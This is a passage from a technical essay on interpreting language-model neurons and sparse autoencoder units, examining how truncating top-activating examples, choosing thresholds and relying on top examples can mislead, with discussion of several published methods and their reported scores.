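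Checking whether a unit still activates on cropped text requires running the model on that text. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this for sparse autoencoder units as a preliminary step in a larger study. They searched two million tokens, in sequences of 128, and collected 15 snippets per unit, each made up of an activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They then dropped any unit that was inactive on more than 10% of its snippets, meaning at least two of the 15.

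Across 112 smaller autoencoders, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 units each, this removed about 35% of units on average. In a larger family trained on Gemma 2 2B, it removed 51% of the units sampled from autoencoders with 65,000 units and 79% of those from autoencoders with a million. The share may rise because larger autoencoders have more specialised units, which may need more context.

These are shares of units, and the share of snippets that failed could be much lower. If every unit had the same chance of failing on a snippet, a failure rate of about 8% would exclude a third of the units, and about 18% would exclude nearly four fifths. But Tian and colleagues counted a unit as active however weak its response. Requiring half the original activation would have excluded at least as many units.

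The figures also don't measure the share of units that have no short trigger, because a unit that fails with ten preceding tokens might succeed with fifteen. The results don't transfer directly to neurons either. Training pushes sparse autoencoder units to be exactly zero on most text, so losing some context can switch one off completely where a neuron would only weaken. Still, this seems to be the only recent measurement of how often cropping fails, and it suggests that ten tokens of context are often too few.

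### Growing the text or cutting it

*Neuron to Graph*, the project that took its data from Neuroscope, starts with the peak token alone and adds the preceding tokens one at a time. Suppose the peak is at position e, and write a(s) for the activation there when the model receives only tokens s to e. The search begins at s = e and moves left until

a(s) / a(1) ≥ 0.5,

which means that the neuron has regained at least half its activation on the full passage. A footnote explains only that the researchers used "empirical guidance" to choose the threshold.

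In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez instead cut tokens from the start of the passage as long as the neuron keeps at least 80% of its activation. They reduced a full news article about a new ballpark in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and", which is enough to activate a neuron that promotes the word "go". They then discarded any text that was still longer than 100 tokens, but they don't report how many texts they discarded, which would have helped answer Nanda's question.

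Activation doesn't always rise as the text gets longer, so shortening the full text can give a different result from starting with a short piece and lengthening it. The example below uses invented activations for a hypothetical neuron that responds to "bass" as a musical instrument, and treats each word as one token.

| Text given to the model | Activation on "bass" |
|---|---|
| bass | 2 |
| play bass | 6 |
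| to play bass | 6 |
| fisherman to play bass | 3 |
| a fisherman to play bass | 3 |
| hired a fisherman to play bass | 4 |
| band hired a fisherman to play bass | 9 |
| The band hired a fisherman to play bass | 10 |

Growing the text from the peak gives "play bass", because its activation of 6 is more than half of 10. Cutting from the start removes only "The", because also removing "band" would lower the activation to 4. This leaves "band hired a fisherman to play bass". The difference isn't simply due to the thresholds, since lowering the cutting threshold to 50% would leave the same text.

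Someone who saw only "play bass" would miss that "fisherman" lowers the activation and that "band" restores it. The longer text contains both words, but it also contains "hired", and a reader can't tell from it which words matter. The full table is more informative than either text alone.

A binary search tests half the passage, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, this takes about ten runs of the model instead of up to a thousand, but it assumes that the activation crosses the threshold only once. On a passage like the one about the fisherman, the result would depend on which lengths the search tested.

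The rules also differ in where they measure the activation. *Neuron to Graph* keeps measuring at the original peak token, while Neo and colleagues take the highest activation anywhere in the remaining text. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 early in a passage and 9 near the end. The second rule would let the researcher cut the original peak, because 9 is more than 80% of 10. That is fine for finding some text that activates the neuron, but the shortened example might no longer contain the token that put the passage on the list.

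### What half an activation leaves out

With a threshold of 50%, a shortened example can lose one of two features that a neuron responds to. In an earlier invented example, a neuron had a weight of 4 for dates and 3 for characters taking out objects, so a sentence with both had an activation of 7. If the search reaches the date first, it stops there because an activation of 4 is 57% of the original, and the shortened example leaves out the object. With a threshold of 80%, the search would have to continue until it included both features.

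Shortening twenty such sentences this way may produce a list that appears to be entirely about dates. Shortening can contribute to the interpretability illusion by making a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. If the object came nearer to the peak, the search would first reach 3, or 43%, and continue to the date. Word order can therefore affect whether the reader sees one feature or two.

Treating half the activation as half the cause can also be misleading. Suppose the dot product of a GELU neuron's input and its weights is 10, and the neuron has a bias of −8. The input to GELU is then 2, and its output is about 1.95. Removing a word that contributes 1 to the dot product lowers the input to 1 and the output to 0.84. The word supplied only a tenth of the dot product, but removing it cuts the activation by more than half.

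A stricter threshold, such as 95%, has drawbacks too, because the search might keep a long stretch of text for the sake of many small effects that no description would mention. Reporting the shortened text at several thresholds, say 50%, 80% and 95%, would be more informative. If all three texts were nearly the same, the choice of threshold would hardly matter for that neuron.

### How much context neurons need

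A neuron's activation trajectory on a passage is its activation at the peak token, plotted against how much of the preceding text remains. *Neuron to Graph* reports average trajectories for 100 neurons in each layer of a six-layer SoLU model. The average activation rose more gradually in later layers as context was restored, so neurons there generally needed more context. A fixed window of ten or twenty tokens is therefore likely to work better for early layers than for late ones.

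The averages are smooth, but individual trajectories usually have distinct jumps. If a hundred neurons each switch on abruptly, but after different amounts of context, their average will rise gradually, so the smooth curve doesn't show that every word contributes a little.

One neuron in layer 4 shows the jumps clearly. Its trajectories on different passages begin with the same five tokens, which spell out "category: reptiles". Further back, the activation jumps whenever the text includes the token "idae", which ends scientific family names such as Gekkonidae, a gecko family. The distance between "idae" and the peak varies between passages, so a display with a fixed window might show "idae" in some examples and omit it from others, although it matters in all of them.

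The model uses SoLU, which makes these trajectories harder to interpret because a neuron's activation depends partly on the inputs to the rest of its layer. In a layer of two neurons with inputs (4, 4), each has an activation of 2. If we remove some context and the inputs become (4, 0), the first neuron's activation rises to 3.93 even though its own input hasn't changed. Some jumps may therefore come from changes in other neurons' inputs. This can't happen directly in a GELU layer, where each neuron's activation depends only on its own input.

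In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) picked 100 neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer model and took the 50 examples that activated each one most. They measured how much the activation changed when they removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Their examples end at the token where they measure the activation, so removing the last token moves the measurement to the token before it.

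Removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the annotators' finding that examples from layers 1 to 9 often ended in the same word, while those from layers 10 to 16 more often came from similar contexts without obvious overlap in wording. The triggering text is easy to find for a neuron that responds to "stadium" only when it is the current word. But a neuron that remains active throughout an article about sport may have hundreds of short triggering texts, and which one survives truncation is partly a matter of chance.

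### From shortened texts to graphs

After shortening the examples, *Neuron to Graph* identifies which of the remaining tokens matter and combines them into a graph that can predict where the neuron will be active. How well the graph predicts this is some evidence about whether the shortened examples contain the text needed to activate the neuron.

To find the important tokens, the method replaces each one with a special padding token and measures the activation again. As Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier paper about the same method, define it, the importance of a token is

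1 − (activation with the token replaced) / (original activation).

If replacing a token reduces the activation from 8 to 2, its importance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the activation stays at 8, its importance is 0. (The later paper prints the fraction upside down, though its explanation in words matches the formula here.) The advantage of replacing a token over deleting it is that the other tokens keep their positions.

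A smaller language model then generates substitutes for the important tokens. The method keeps a new text if it activates the neuron at least half as strongly as the shortened text does. Because the shortened text may produce only half the original activation, a substitute can enter the graph with a quarter of the original activation.

Each path through the graph leads from the necessary context to a peak token, with placeholders for tokens that don't matter. The placeholders let the reptile neuron's graph include "idae" without specifying how far back it occurs. Another neuron's graph has three separate pieces, with a phrase in Dutch, one in English and one in Swedish. Shortening the examples makes this neuron's polysemanticity easier to see, because the rest of the passages no longer obscures it.

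To test the graphs, the researchers built each neuron's graph from ten of its 20 Neuroscope passages and used it to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing if it reached half its maximum activation. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are. The table gives averages over the neurons in each layer.

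| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The graphs did better than a table of every token that had activated the neuron. That table ignores context, and its F1 was 0.53 in layer 0 and 0.27 in layer 5. A second table also required the five preceding tokens to match exactly. Its precision was 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5, but its recall was only 0.13 and 0.26, because the same sequence of six tokens rarely occurs twice.

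Precision is low in later layers. In layer 5, only 38% of the firings that a typical graph predicts actually occur. The tokens in the graph came from texts that activated the neuron on their own, but they often don't activate it in another passage. Either the other passage contains something that lowers the activation, as "fisherman" did, or the graph has lost some necessary context.

Something other than truncation may have caused the loss of context. The placeholders accept any token, so the graph is less specific than the shortened texts it was built from. The method also can't recognise a concept expressed in different words, and when a later-layer neuron responds to a broad topic, ten passages will contain only a few of the words that could express it. The F1 score measures all of these steps together.

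Even the good scores in early layers are limited evidence, because the test passages are themselves top examples. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that they left out weaker activations. A high score therefore means that the shortened texts capture what the top examples have in common, but it does not show what happens on the rest of the corpus. On a random sample of 50 neurons per layer, Foote and colleagues had obtained slightly higher scores, from 0.74 in layer 0 down to 0.42 in layer 5.

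Computing time is probably not why Nanda's question remains unanswered. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons in the model took about 48 hours on a single graphics card, or about nine seconds per neuron. The researchers must already have calculated the length of every shortened example, and a histogram of those lengths would show how often the method produces a short one.

### Redundant cues

Nanda uses an imaginary Eiffel Tower neuron to show how easy it is to misjudge which tokens are necessary. The model splits the name into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and the neuron activates on " Tower". Deleting "Eiffel" switches the neuron off, while deleting everything before "Eiffel" has no effect. Both results fit a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower", but they also fit one that checks only for " E" and "iff" and accepts any token in place of "el".

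Truncation can't show that "el" has an importance of 0, because it removes text only from the beginning of the passage and keeps everything from the cut to the peak. If it keeps " E" and "iff", it has to keep "el" as well. Replacing one token at a time would show that "el" is unimportant.

That test fails when the cues are redundant. Suppose the neuron needs at least two of " E", "iff" and "el". Replacing any one of them leaves two, so the activation doesn't change and all three have an importance of 0. A researcher who relied on this test would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to " Tower" regardless of what comes before it, when replacing two of the three tokens would switch the neuron off.

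Truncation handles this case better. It starts at " Tower" and adds tokens to the left, first "el" and then "iff", stopping at "iffel Tower". The leftmost remaining token is always the one that lifted the activation above the threshold, so truncation removes much of the redundancy. This is one reason to shorten the text before measuring the importance of each token, as *Neuron to Graph* does.

When several parts of a text would each activate the neuron, the shortened text shows only one of them. Suppose an article mentions an iguana just before the activation peak and a gecko two paragraphs earlier, and either would activate the neuron. Truncation always keeps the iguana and cuts the gecko. A reader who sees only ten or twenty examples might conclude that the neuron detects iguanas, although with enough examples, geckos should appear closer to the peak in some other article.

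Testing combinations of tokens would solve the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs and about a million possible subsets. A practical compromise is to replace whole phrases, or to replace a different random half of the tokens a few hundred times, and see which combinations keep the neuron active. Nanda's list also includes adding random noise to each token's vector and swapping in a random token. Both methods avoid the padding token, which may be unfamiliar to the model, but they still miss redundant cues if the researcher changes only one token at a time.

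Shortening is particularly awkward for a neuron that responds to repetition. *Neuron to Graph* describes one that responds to many unrelated tokens, provided that they belong to a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Its shortened examples have no words in common, and each must be long enough to include both occurrences of the sequence.

Neo and colleagues had the same difficulty with attention heads. They gave GPT-4 two sets of shortened texts, one where a head had helped activate the neuron and one where it hadn't, and asked how the sets differed. When the real difference was a repeated phrase, GPT-4 sometimes answered that the first set was longer. It was longer, but only because truncation had kept enough text to include the repetition. Full passages would not have given GPT-4 this misleading clue, although long passages caused it other problems.

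### Short texts as unusual inputs

Cutting the start of a passage also moves the remaining tokens to earlier positions and makes one of them the first token of the input. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so " bass" enters the model with a different vector at position 1 than at position 500. In many models, attention heads often attend to the first token when nothing else in the text is relevant to them.

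Growing the text leftwards is especially prone to this problem, because the first test uses the peak token alone, which puts it at the start of the text. Some neurons may respond to the beginning of a text, whatever the token. If such a neuron reaches half its original activation in this test, the search ends with a one-token example, and the reader would conclude that the neuron detects that token.

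A text may also fail to activate a unit because too little comes before the triggering words. Tian and colleagues looked at texts that a language model had written to activate particular units. In about 30% of them, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the unit. Most of these texts still activated the unit, but failures were more common when the preceding text was shorter. Of eight easily interpretable units that failed on every text, three may have failed because their texts began immediately with the triggering words.

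It isn't clear how much of this is due to position, because a shorter beginning also contains fewer cues. One can separate the two by putting a few hundred tokens from an unrelated document in front of the shortened example and measuring the activation again. If the neuron regains its activation, the short text was sufficient and only its position had lowered the activation. Repeating this with several unrelated documents would also show whether the text triggers the neuron in general or only on its own, a question raised by the graphs' low precision.

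Shortening an example can also change how it is tokenised. Cutting a list of tokens avoids this, but many people cut the displayed text and then tokenise it again. A leading space is easy to lose, and without it " Claire", which may be a single token, can become "Cl" and "aire". The neuron then receives a different input at a different position. Nanda advises splitting the text into tokens before editing it and checking that each piece remains a single token.

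Even minor tidying can have this effect. Neo and colleagues replaced line breaks with spaces after shortening their texts. This makes the texts easier to read, but GPT-4 didn't see exactly the text that had activated the neuron. For a neuron involved in program code or poetry, the line breaks might have been what activated it.

Research on whole models had already shown that an input can lose its meaning when shortened, even though the model's prediction stays the same. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a method they called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from an input as long as the prediction doesn't change. In one example, a model used a short paragraph to answer a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When they reduced the question to the single word "did", the model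 gave the same answer with more confidence.

The model learned from complete questions, so its behaviour on the one-word question "did" is a poor guide to how it reads a complete one. Similarly, a neuron that reaches 60% of its activation on a fragment might be responding to something that rarely occurs in ordinary text. The risk is probably smaller for truncation than for input reduction, because truncation keeps an unbroken stretch of real text, while input reduction can leave a few scattered words. The risk is greatest when the shortened example is only one or two tokens long.

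### The same activation with a different effect

Suppose a shortened example passes every test so far and activates the neuron exactly as much as the full passage did. The neuron then adds the same vector to the residual stream, but the effect on the model's predictions can still be quite different, because the rest of the stream has changed.

For example, suppose the "go" neuron raises the score of "go" by 2 before the model turns its scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of "go" by e², or about 7.4. If the probability of "go" in the short text would otherwise be 10%, the neuron raises it to 45%. If the earlier text in the full passage has already raised the probability to 95%, the neuron raises it only to 99%. The short text therefore makes the neuron look more important than it is in the full passage.

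A neuron's effects in the full and shortened passages can differ in more ways if it is in an earlier layer, because later neurons and attention heads may combine its output with information from the text the researcher removed. For example, a neuron that responds to a person's surname might help the model recall that person's profession when the full name appears, but do nothing useful when only the surname remains.

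A shortened example is better evidence about what activates a neuron than about what the neuron does. Nanda's list includes comparing the top examples with the tokens that the neuron's output weights promote. Finding those tokens requires no text, and the method works best in the last layer. To compare the two texts directly, a researcher can set the neuron to its average activation, first in the full passage and then in the shortened one, and record how much the next-token probabilities change each time. If the two changes are similar, the researcher can use the short text to study the neuron's effect as well as its input. In a related test, Neo and colleagues switched off attention heads and measured the probability of the neuron's token, but they didn't compare shortened texts with the originals.

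## Whether a neuron responds only to what its top examples show

A neuron may respond mostly to other things at weaker activations, even if its top twenty examples all mention boats in every corpus a researcher cares about and shortening the passages confirms that the mentions of boats activate it.

### Precision and recall

A neuron's precision for boats is the share of its firings that occur on mentions of boats. Its recall is the share of mentions of boats on which it fires. The claim that a neuron responds only to boats is about precision. A neuron that responded only to sailing boats would have perfect precision for boats but low recall. Both numbers depend on the minimum activation that counts as firing, which the researcher has to choose first.

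The figures in this table are invented. The corpus mentions boats 1,000 times.

| Minimum activation | Firings | Firings on boats | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3% |
| 4 | 300 | 200 | 67% | 20% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 500 | 17% | 50% |

The neuron's top twenty examples are all about boats because they all have activations above 8. Among all activations of 1 or more, only one in six is on text about boats.

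The top twenty passages are all about boats, but a random twenty of the neuron's 3,000 firings would include only three or so about boats. Twenty out of twenty would be good evidence if the passages were a random sample, because the chance of that result would be below 5% unless the precision was above 86%. A researcher can get a fair estimate from sixty passages by drawing twenty random firings from each range of activation (1 to 4, 4 to 8, and above 8) and weighting the results by the number of firings in each range.

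Top examples can't be used to measure recall, because the neuron fires in all of them. Measuring recall requires texts about boats chosen without regard to activation. Recall matters because a vague description can have high precision. On an English corpus, the description "English text" has a precision of nearly 1 for almost any neuron, but its recall is tiny.

(The scores for *Neuron to Graph* use the two terms the other way round, because they treat the graph as the detector and the neuron's firings as the thing to detect.)

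### Firings below the top twenty

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular features. It used sparse probes, which are classifiers that take only a few neurons' activations as input. A probe limited to one neuron amounts to a threshold on that neuron's activation, so the best such probe identifies the neuron that best detects the feature.

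Some features were compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors". The team compared each compound with word pairs that shared only its first or second word, such as "social" followed by something else. Many single neurons' activations separated the two almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others. When the search covered ten billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A reader of that list would probably conclude that the neuron responds only to that fragment of German.

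A high score on a test set can mislead in much the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen tokens with an F1 above 0.95. Yet titles made up less than half of all its firings.

These results are compatible because precision depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of title tokens and 1% of other tokens. In a test set with equal numbers of title and other tokens, its precision is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or 99%. In a corpus where titles make up 1% of the tokens, it is 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0099), or 49%.

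The rest of the real neuron's firings were on section titles, so "titles" would have been a better description than "paper titles". Neuron 111's description can't be broadened in this way, because "prime factors" and "Schönhe" have nothing obvious in common. Low precision can therefore mean either that a neuron is polysemantic or that its description is too narrow, and someone has to read the other firings to find out which.

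Averaging a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary quickly shows more than the top examples do. The team did this for neurons that a probe had identified as detecting the names of particular types of athlete. Most responded to words about a sport in general, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues found that some neurons still seemed to respond to a single feature across the whole distribution of their activations. One is active on French text and almost nowhere else, although it also fires on French names in other languages. Another is active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. The researchers think these neurons are probably monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove. A feature that occurs once in a hundred million tokens won't affect any summary statistic, so they suggest looking for it in the top examples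 from text where the neuron should be inactive.

Sampling a little below the top isn't always enough. Foote used a cut-off of 75% of the maximum activation. If the boat neuron had a maximum of 10, the cut-off would be 7.5, and most of the 2,500 firings on other subjects would still be too weak to appear.

### GPT-4's explanations on new sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's best explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons as claims about everything a neuron does. By their count, about 1,700 neurons had explanations with a correlation score of at least 0.8, and they picked 300 of these neurons at random.

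To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that an explanation covered, put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure precision, they searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered the words responsible. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and left out the rest.

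The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of the firings. The paper treats the explanation as the prediction, so it calls the first figure precision and the second recall. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when neurons were paired with explanations at random, so the explanations did much better than chance. But half of the firings in the test were on text that the explanations didn't cover, even though these were supposed to be the best 0.6% of the explanations.

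Some neurons miss text that fits their description and also fire on unrelated text. A neuron described as detecting days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as detecting four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

The test's threshold may have been too strict, but the team's results suggest that this isn't the main problem. The test counted any activation above zero as a firing. With GELU, that includes an activation of 0.01, which a researcher might reasonably ignore. In a second version, the team fitted a probe to the single neuron, which in effect replaced zero with the most informative threshold. The average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

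An explanation can get a correlation score of 0.8 and still cover text that doesn't activate the neuron, because the scoring text contains so few relevant cases. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and is given the explanation "2000 and 2001". The score uses five top examples and five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of the phrases it covers don't activate the neuron.

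Within the sample, the F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. Every neuron in the sample had an original score between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even if the score were a good guide overall.

Vague wording makes both kinds of error harder to define. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the words "related to". Before measuring precision, a researcher should write down a few borderline cases and decide whether the description covers them.

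### Text that no corpus contains

A corpus search can find only text that somebody has already written. If a neuron responds to two subjects that rarely occur together, the corpus may have no passage that contains both, and the top examples may show only one.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to avoid this problem by constructing text. Their model was a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, trained on about 566,000 image captions. At each of five positions, they started with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary, then adjusted the proportions to raise a unit's activation while gradually forcing each blend towards a single word.

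The constructed texts reached higher activations than the best five-word sequences in the corpus. For a unit associated with the word "race", the corpus search found "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the constructed text, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. Only the constructed text showed that the unit responds to motorbikes as well as horses.

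This unit was in the model's output layer, where its activation is the model's score for "race" as the next word. Text about horses and text about motorbikes both make "race" more likely. Someone who saw only the activating text might call the unit polysemantic, even though it has a single, clear effect on the output.

The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started each run from one of a neuron's top ten corpus sentences, so they expected at least to match the corpus. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. In many others it ended lower than it began, especially when the method could change the whole sentence.

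Bäuerle and Wexler traced part of the failure to the blending. For one neuron, "hands" was the best word for one position, but it had little weight in the early blends and the process soon ruled it out. That left three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. They also found that words similar to a strongly activating word, such as "for", often had little effect, so a method that moves gradually from word to word has no rise in activation to follow toward the best one.

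In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar avoided blends and replaced one whole token at a time. Their algorithm maximises

activation − λ × cross-entropy,

where cross-entropy measures how improbable the text is, on average per token, according to the model. A large λ favours ordinary-looking text and a small one favours high activations. They kept eight texts at once, each with a different λ, so a run ends with a range from fairly natural sentences to gibberish.

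Texts optimised to activate the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B activated it more strongly than its top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for real twelve-token snippets, the optimised texts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus examples. The highest activation, about 10.2, came from a text with a cross-entropy of 8.2, far outside the normal range.

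Optimisation doesn't always find higher activations than a corpus search. For random directions in the residual stream, searching 100 million tokens found slightly higher values than optimisation did when the optimised text had to be reasonably fluent. Optimisation is also unreliable, and over sixty runs on the "example" neuron, the best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

In the runs with weaker results, Thompson and colleagues found many other kinds of text that took the neuron up to 5, but activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples. "Phrases about examples" therefore describes the upper half of the neuron's range well but the lower half poorly. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the highest activations came from a mixture of list numbers, words like "modules", and "depending", so the upper half of its range had no single theme.

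A higher maximum alone doesn't refute the claim that a neuron responds only to one thing, since the most extreme text may just contain more of the same feature. A better test would be to reject every text that fits the neuron's description and see how high the activation still goes. Thompson and colleagues used a similar restriction when they optimised text to make the model predict "dog", rejecting every candidate that contained the word. If the "example" neuron still reached 9 without any phrase to do with examples, the claim would be false. A low maximum would be weaker evidence for the claim, because so many optimisation runs get stuck.

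Optimised text is often too strange for a reader to describe. *ContextBench* (2025) tries to make it more fluent by keeping the tokens that activate the unit most and having another model replace the rest.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several things, the obvious remedy is to give it several descriptions. *NeuronScope* splits broad descriptions into conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the most central condition in each group. GPT-4o then revises each of these conditions over up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round, and the system keeps the candidate with the best correlation score on held-out text.

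The table gives the range of average scores over the four layers tested in each model, with and without this revision.

| Model | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision helps in every layer, by between 0.05 and 0.10. But the versions of the system with and without revision produce the same number of descriptions, so this comparison doesn't show that several descriptions are better than one. The only comparison with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues is a few examples printed side by side. The tests covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well respond to more things than a typical neuron does.

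A worked example in the paper suggests that grouping can split one pattern into several and lose another, so the number of meanings also calls for some caution. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, GPT-4o split the three original explanations into sixteen conditions, and the system ended with six descriptions. Three of these concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in code, and two others concern faulty code and incomplete code. Most readers would count fewer than six separate features. Two of the sixteen conditions were about calculation, the whole subject of one original explanation, but calculation is missing from the final list.

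*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) clusters a neuron's top texts before describing them. PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts of web text by the neuron's average activation and samples 1,000 evenly from across the top 1%. It sorts these into five clusters by meaning, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. If the five descriptions are similar, PRISM treats the neuron as close to monosemantic.

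Averaging favours neurons that stay active for a long time. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token and is silent on the other 511 averages about 0.02, so a steady activation of 0.05 would rank above it. A rare but strong trigger could therefore fall outside the top 1%.

To test a description, the researchers generate new text that fits it and compare the neuron's activations on that text with those on ordinary text. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated text activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen ordinary text does. A useless description scores 0.5. These are the averages for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

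| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM's descriptions of other neurons, reassigned at random | 0.65 | 0.52 |

GPT-4's single explanations of the same model scored 0.64. The researchers emphasise the comparison with PRISM's 0.85, but that is the score for the best of five descriptions, and even random descriptions reach 0.65 when the best of five is chosen. On average, PRISM's descriptions score no better than GPT-4's. The 0.85 does show that one of the five is usually good, but the other four must average about 0.60, only a little better than chance. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of five scored 0.71 and the average was 0.52, so the other four averaged about 0.47 and were probably of no use.

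PRISM gives varied descriptions to a neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly monosemantic, including quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. The neuron may respond to all three, but varied descriptions are convincing only if each one scores well individually, because the clustering always produces five groups and a language model will find something to describe in each.

Both systems score one description at a time. To find out whether a neuron responds only to the things on its list, one would have to draw random firings and measure the share that fit at least one description, which would be the precision of the whole list. If five descriptions together covered 90% of the firings, the neuron would be polysemantic but well described.

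### Whether weak activations matter

Someone could accept all these results and still defend describing a neuron by its top examples. If the neuron's weak activations hardly affect the output, a description that ignores them leaves out little of importance.

But weak activations can add up to more than the strong ones. If the average activation in the invented table is 9 in the top range, 5 in the middle and 2 at the bottom, boats account for only about 25% of the neuron's total activation, compared with 17% of its firings.

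This assumes that later layers respond to every contribution in proportion to its size, but they may not. A later neuron with a large negative bias stays nearly inactive until its input is large enough, so a small contribution on its own might have no effect.

The French neuron is some evidence that weak activations can be harmless. When Gurnee and colleagues held the neuron at zero in the smallest model, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 8% on French text. Removing a French neuron from the largest model raised that loss by only 0.2%. In both cases, predictions on other text hardly changed, so whatever else these neurons responded to seems to have mattered little.

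But the team had chosen these neurons because they were unusually good detectors. Also, if a neuron fires on one English token in ten thousand, removing it could ruin the prediction at that token but barely change the average loss on English.

Compound words provide the clearest evidence that a neuron can respond to more than its top examples show. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other things, sometimes more strongly, so "social security" may not appear among its top examples. But when they added the three activations, the total was higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else.

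Suppose "social security" gives each of the three neurons an activation of 2, while some other phrase gives one of them 4 and the other two 0. A later neuron that adds all three activations and ignores totals below 5 will respond to "social security", which totals 6, but not to the other phrase, which totals 4. The weaker activations would then determine the output, and the stronger one would have no effect. The three neurons carry enough information for this, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it this way.

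To test effects on the output more directly, Huang and colleagues took a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of some neurons with their values from the same prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by the score of their GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on the other words in the prompts worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

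So a neuron's behaviour over all the tokens in a task was a much better guide to its effect than an explanation written from its top examples. Even the better method needed hundreds of neurons, and the team never found a task where changing one neuron was enough. This seems to conflict with the "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found in Llama. Differences in models, tasks or methods may explain the conflict. Arora and colleagues multiplied activations by factors as large as four, whereas Huang and colleagues used only values that the neurons had taken on a similar prompt.

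A more direct test would separate strong activations from weak ones. A researcher could choose a threshold, such as half the neuron's maximum, and run the model over a corpus twice, once with the neuron's activations below the threshold set to zero and once with those above it set to zero. The changes in the model's predictions at each token would show whether the strong or weak activations mattered more, and where.

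This test is worth repeating with groups of neurons because neurons, like cues in a passage, can be redundant, so each may look unimportant when tested alone.

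## Whether learned features escape the problem

Many researchers have responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for other units to read. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that they had used a sparse autoencoder to find "better units of analysis than individual neurons" in a small transformer. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. If each of the new units responds to only one feature, anyone who recognises that feature in the top examples has understood the unit, and the interpretability illusion should not arise.

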